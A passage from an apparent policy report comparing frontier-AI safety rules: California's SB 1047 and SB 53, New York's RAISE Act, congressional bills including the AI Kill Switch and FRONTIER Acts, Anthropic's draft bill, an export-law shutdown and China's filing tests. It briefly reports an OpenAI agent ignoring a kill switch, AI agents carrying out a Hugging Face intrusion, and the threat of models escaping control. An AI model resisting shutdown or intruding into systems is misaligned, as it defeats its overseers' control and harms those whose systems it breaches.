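The developer has a better argument under "reasonable assurance". If the trial is the only evidence and its errors are normally distributed, there is about a 94 per cent chance that the true increase is below 20 points. However, the text also required assurance that the model would not come close to a hazardous capability. If "close" starts at 15 points, the chance that the true increase is below that level is about 72 per cent, which few people would consider assurance.

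Under "reasonable care", a court would look mainly at the developer's conduct, asking whether a sensible company would have run a larger trial or added stronger filters before release. A developer could take reasonable care and still release a model that later proved dangerous, although the separate ban on unreasonable risk might apply.

Legislators therefore shifted the burden of proof from the model's safety to the developer's behaviour, which is much easier to prove. No version gave the state the power to approve a model. The developer judged its own evidence first, and the state had to go to court if it disagreed. Even the February text was weaker than affirmative safety in this respect.

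### Disclosure laws in three states

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to propose a framework for frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, passed the state Senate 37 to 0 and became law in September 2025.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state. The law does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

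The developer in the example could therefore release its model under SB 53 after describing its assessment. If its framework ruled out releasing any model whose interval crossed 20 points, the release would break the law, because a developer must follow its framework. But it can rewrite the framework and publish its reasons, as Anthropic did with its policy in 2026. The maximum penalty is also only $1 million per violation, about an hour and a half of earnings for a model that makes $6 billion a year.

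New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law drops the prohibition and closely follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

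Illinois's law, SB 315, adds outside audits. An auditor can catch a company misdescribing its tests or ignoring its own plan, which a state official reading published documents would probably miss. But Amodei groups the Illinois law with the other two as transparency legislation, and an audit checks the company but is not a permit for its model.

None of the three states can withhold approval of a new model. Amodei explains that Anthropic supported this approach because a law written before the risks were clear might impose useless paperwork and miss the real dangers, whereas disclosure would provide the evidence for more precise rules later.

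Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. The states would first have to persuade a judge. If they succeeded, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it could resume testing.

### Bills in Congress

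The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers could not deploy a system until they had shown that they complied with the programme, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

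Of the main congressional bills, this one has the default rule closest to affirmative safety, but it does not require developers to show that their systems are safe. A developer could comply with the programme by supplying information and undergoing tests, even if its model performed badly. The Energy Secretary would use the results to plan permanent oversight. The Secretary could also propose a new definition of the covered systems, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

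Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways of suspending their systems or shutting them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A developer would have to show that it could stop a system, which is only one part of showing that the system is safe. Even this part may be difficult. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and staff had to stop it by hand.

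Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Under the bill, developers would publish plans for managing severe risks and submit to review by independent, government-licensed organisations. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines this as a risk that is "present or impending".

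Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to act earlier, by making companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December.

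### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic circulated its own draft, the AEGIS Act, in the autumn of 2026. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block a model. The danger would have to exceed a threshold for casualties or damage and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Independent evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that companies could pay these evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The draft would bar every other federal agency from halting a model and override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

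Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model has a one in 100 chance of enabling a biological attack within a year, which is 1,000 times the limit of one in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggest. A judge could still decide that such an unlikely attack was not imminent, and the model would stay available.

The procedure could also be too slow for a danger like the Hugging Face breach. The agents' intrusion peaked over about three days, and an evaluator would have that long just to report a finding, before the department went to court. The breach probably would not have met the draft's threshold anyway, since it killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

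Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply a standard high enough to guard against abuse but not so high that the government never uses the power when it is needed. He said that the risk threshold came from existing California law, that a court could also stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and that Anthropic was willing to revise the terms.

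Mowshowitz welcomes the power over internal use, which earlier proposals lacked, but thinks the government should be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court. He notes that Cimino compared the procedure to emergency powers over workplaces and chemicals, where the possible harm is limited. He also worries that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

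Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The most important difference is that, in an emergency, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act without first persuading a judge, so the model would be suspended while the company disputed the decision.

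Anthropic's draft is hard to reconcile with what Amodei had written in June. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted their release "blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety standards (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). An aircraft maker must satisfy the regulator before its plane carries passengers, but under the draft a model could serve millions of customers until the regulator satisfied a judge.

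### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation that go well beyond the draft. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he wants:

- risk assessments before developers train models or use them internally, as well as before release
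- mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, with power to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help build its successors
- limits on capability that a developer may pass only if its safeguards have improved to match.

The last principle comes closest to affirmative safety, because progress would stop at a limit unless the safeguards were ready. It resembles the limits that Altman and Brockman proposed the same day. Amodei's outline does not specify how strong the evidence about the safeguards must be.

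The waiting period would delay even a model with excellent evidence of safety, and it would end after a fixed time. Testers could use those weeks to find problems. But if the company could proceed automatically afterward, the rule would share a weakness of the 1976 chemicals law, which let production start by default after 90 days.

Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. It has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay is better evidence of the company's intentions than an essay, because the company gives something up by waiting, but Anthropic can end it at any time.

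Amodei would let states adopt stricter rules than the federal ones and would keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. For that reason, he also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Critics quoted by Common Dreams doubt the plan and the company. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks the waiting periods are too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Bullock agrees with much of the essay but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has backed did not attempt what the essay describes. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong laws but says it could easily prove him wrong by supporting one.

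Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case. They argue that scientists can't reliably determine a model's future dangers, so official approval could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The objection applies to affirmative safety as well as to Amodei's plan. It is strongest if regulators would accept weak evidence, since a regulator that refused every inadequate case would approve few models.

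Until Congress acts, the main federal arrangement is the voluntary White House accord described earlier. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company backing out would be enough to endanger the public. The accord does not require a company to wait if its auditor is not convinced.

### Holding back a model with export law

A federal order has nevertheless stopped models from operating. The Commerce Department's order against foreign users, described earlier, led Anthropic to shut off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The government lifted the order on 30 June and customers regained access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

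The government did not publish the legal basis for the order. According to Lawfare, it was probably the Export Administration Regulations, which let the department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. These rules exist to keep technology from adversaries, so they include no test of whether a model is safe for the American public.

For nearly three weeks, the two models stayed off the market by default. Affirmative safety would also make a developer wait, but the developer would know what it had to show. In this case, the government published neither its evidence nor the standard Anthropic had to meet. An article in Just Security said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models rather than those of other American companies, and noted speculation about an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

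The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the department publish criteria for restricting a model already in use, and that Congress then write them into law. Companies could plan for these criteria, and outsiders could judge whether the government had acted on evidence. Mowshowitz would keep the government's power to act quickly but require a formal procedure and allow a prompt challenge in court. He says the government's improvised approach damaged relations with American allies and made American technology look unreliable.

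### Security assessments in China

China requires official clearance before many companies can offer generative AI to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, these services include most public chatbots. Provincial officials examine the application and test the service before sending the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

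The procedure, though called "filing," works much like premarket approval, because a provider whose application fails can't lawfully launch. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so, like the European and many of the American rules, they would not have stopped a company from running a research prototype like OpenAI's internally.

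A technical standard from February 2024 specifies what the provider must show, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept the same approach. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, harm to the national image, discrimination, and infringement of privacy or copyright. Its tests have numerical pass marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
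| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a provider from passing with a service that refuses everything. Chinese officials limit both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, while many Western proposals leave those limits to the market.

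The pass marks are much better suited to controlling ordinary content than to preventing a catastrophe. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which is 10,000 times the failure rate of one in 100,000 allowed in the earlier example about biological weapons. The provider mainly has to prove that its service seldom produces content the government prohibits, so a model could pass every test and still be very good at finding weaknesses in software.

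The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, 238 of them filed that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Applications built on a model that has already been through the process can register with local officials instead. China's experience is good evidence that a government can review hundreds of AI services a year before they reach the public, at least when it has decided exactly what to test. It is much weaker evidence that officials could review frontier models for catastrophic risks, because there is no agreed set of questions for such a review.

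China's government recognises these other dangers. In September 2025 a body under the Cyberspace Administration published a second version of its AI safety governance framework, which discusses loss of control and misuse for weapons. But the framework is guidance, and a provider can file without showing that it has dealt with those risks.

### The four questions in both countries

| Rule or proposal | Who produces the evidence | How strong it must be | Who judges it | The default |
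|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | The developer | Enough to show reasonable care and no unreasonable risk | The developer, then a court if the state sues | Release goes ahead |
| SB 53 and RAISE as amended | The developer | Whatever its own published framework requires | The developer; the state can penalise breaches | Release goes ahead |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, with outside audits | No official level of acceptable risk | The developer, checked by an auditor | Release goes ahead |
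| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | The developer | Compliance with a testing programme | The Energy Department | Deployment waits |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer and a licensed verifier | To stop a model, an imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | Release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, with evaluators' reports | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold | A federal judge | Release goes ahead |
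| Amodei's limits | The developer, with outside tests | Safeguards that match the model's abilities | A government authority | Progress can stop at the limit |
| White House accord | The company | Its own controls, with no legal standard | The company and its auditor | Release goes ahead |
| Export-law order | Nobody in public | Not published | The Commerce Department | Access stays off until the order ends |
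| China's filing rules | The provider | Fixed pass marks, mostly for content | The Cyberspace Administration and local officials | Public launch waits |
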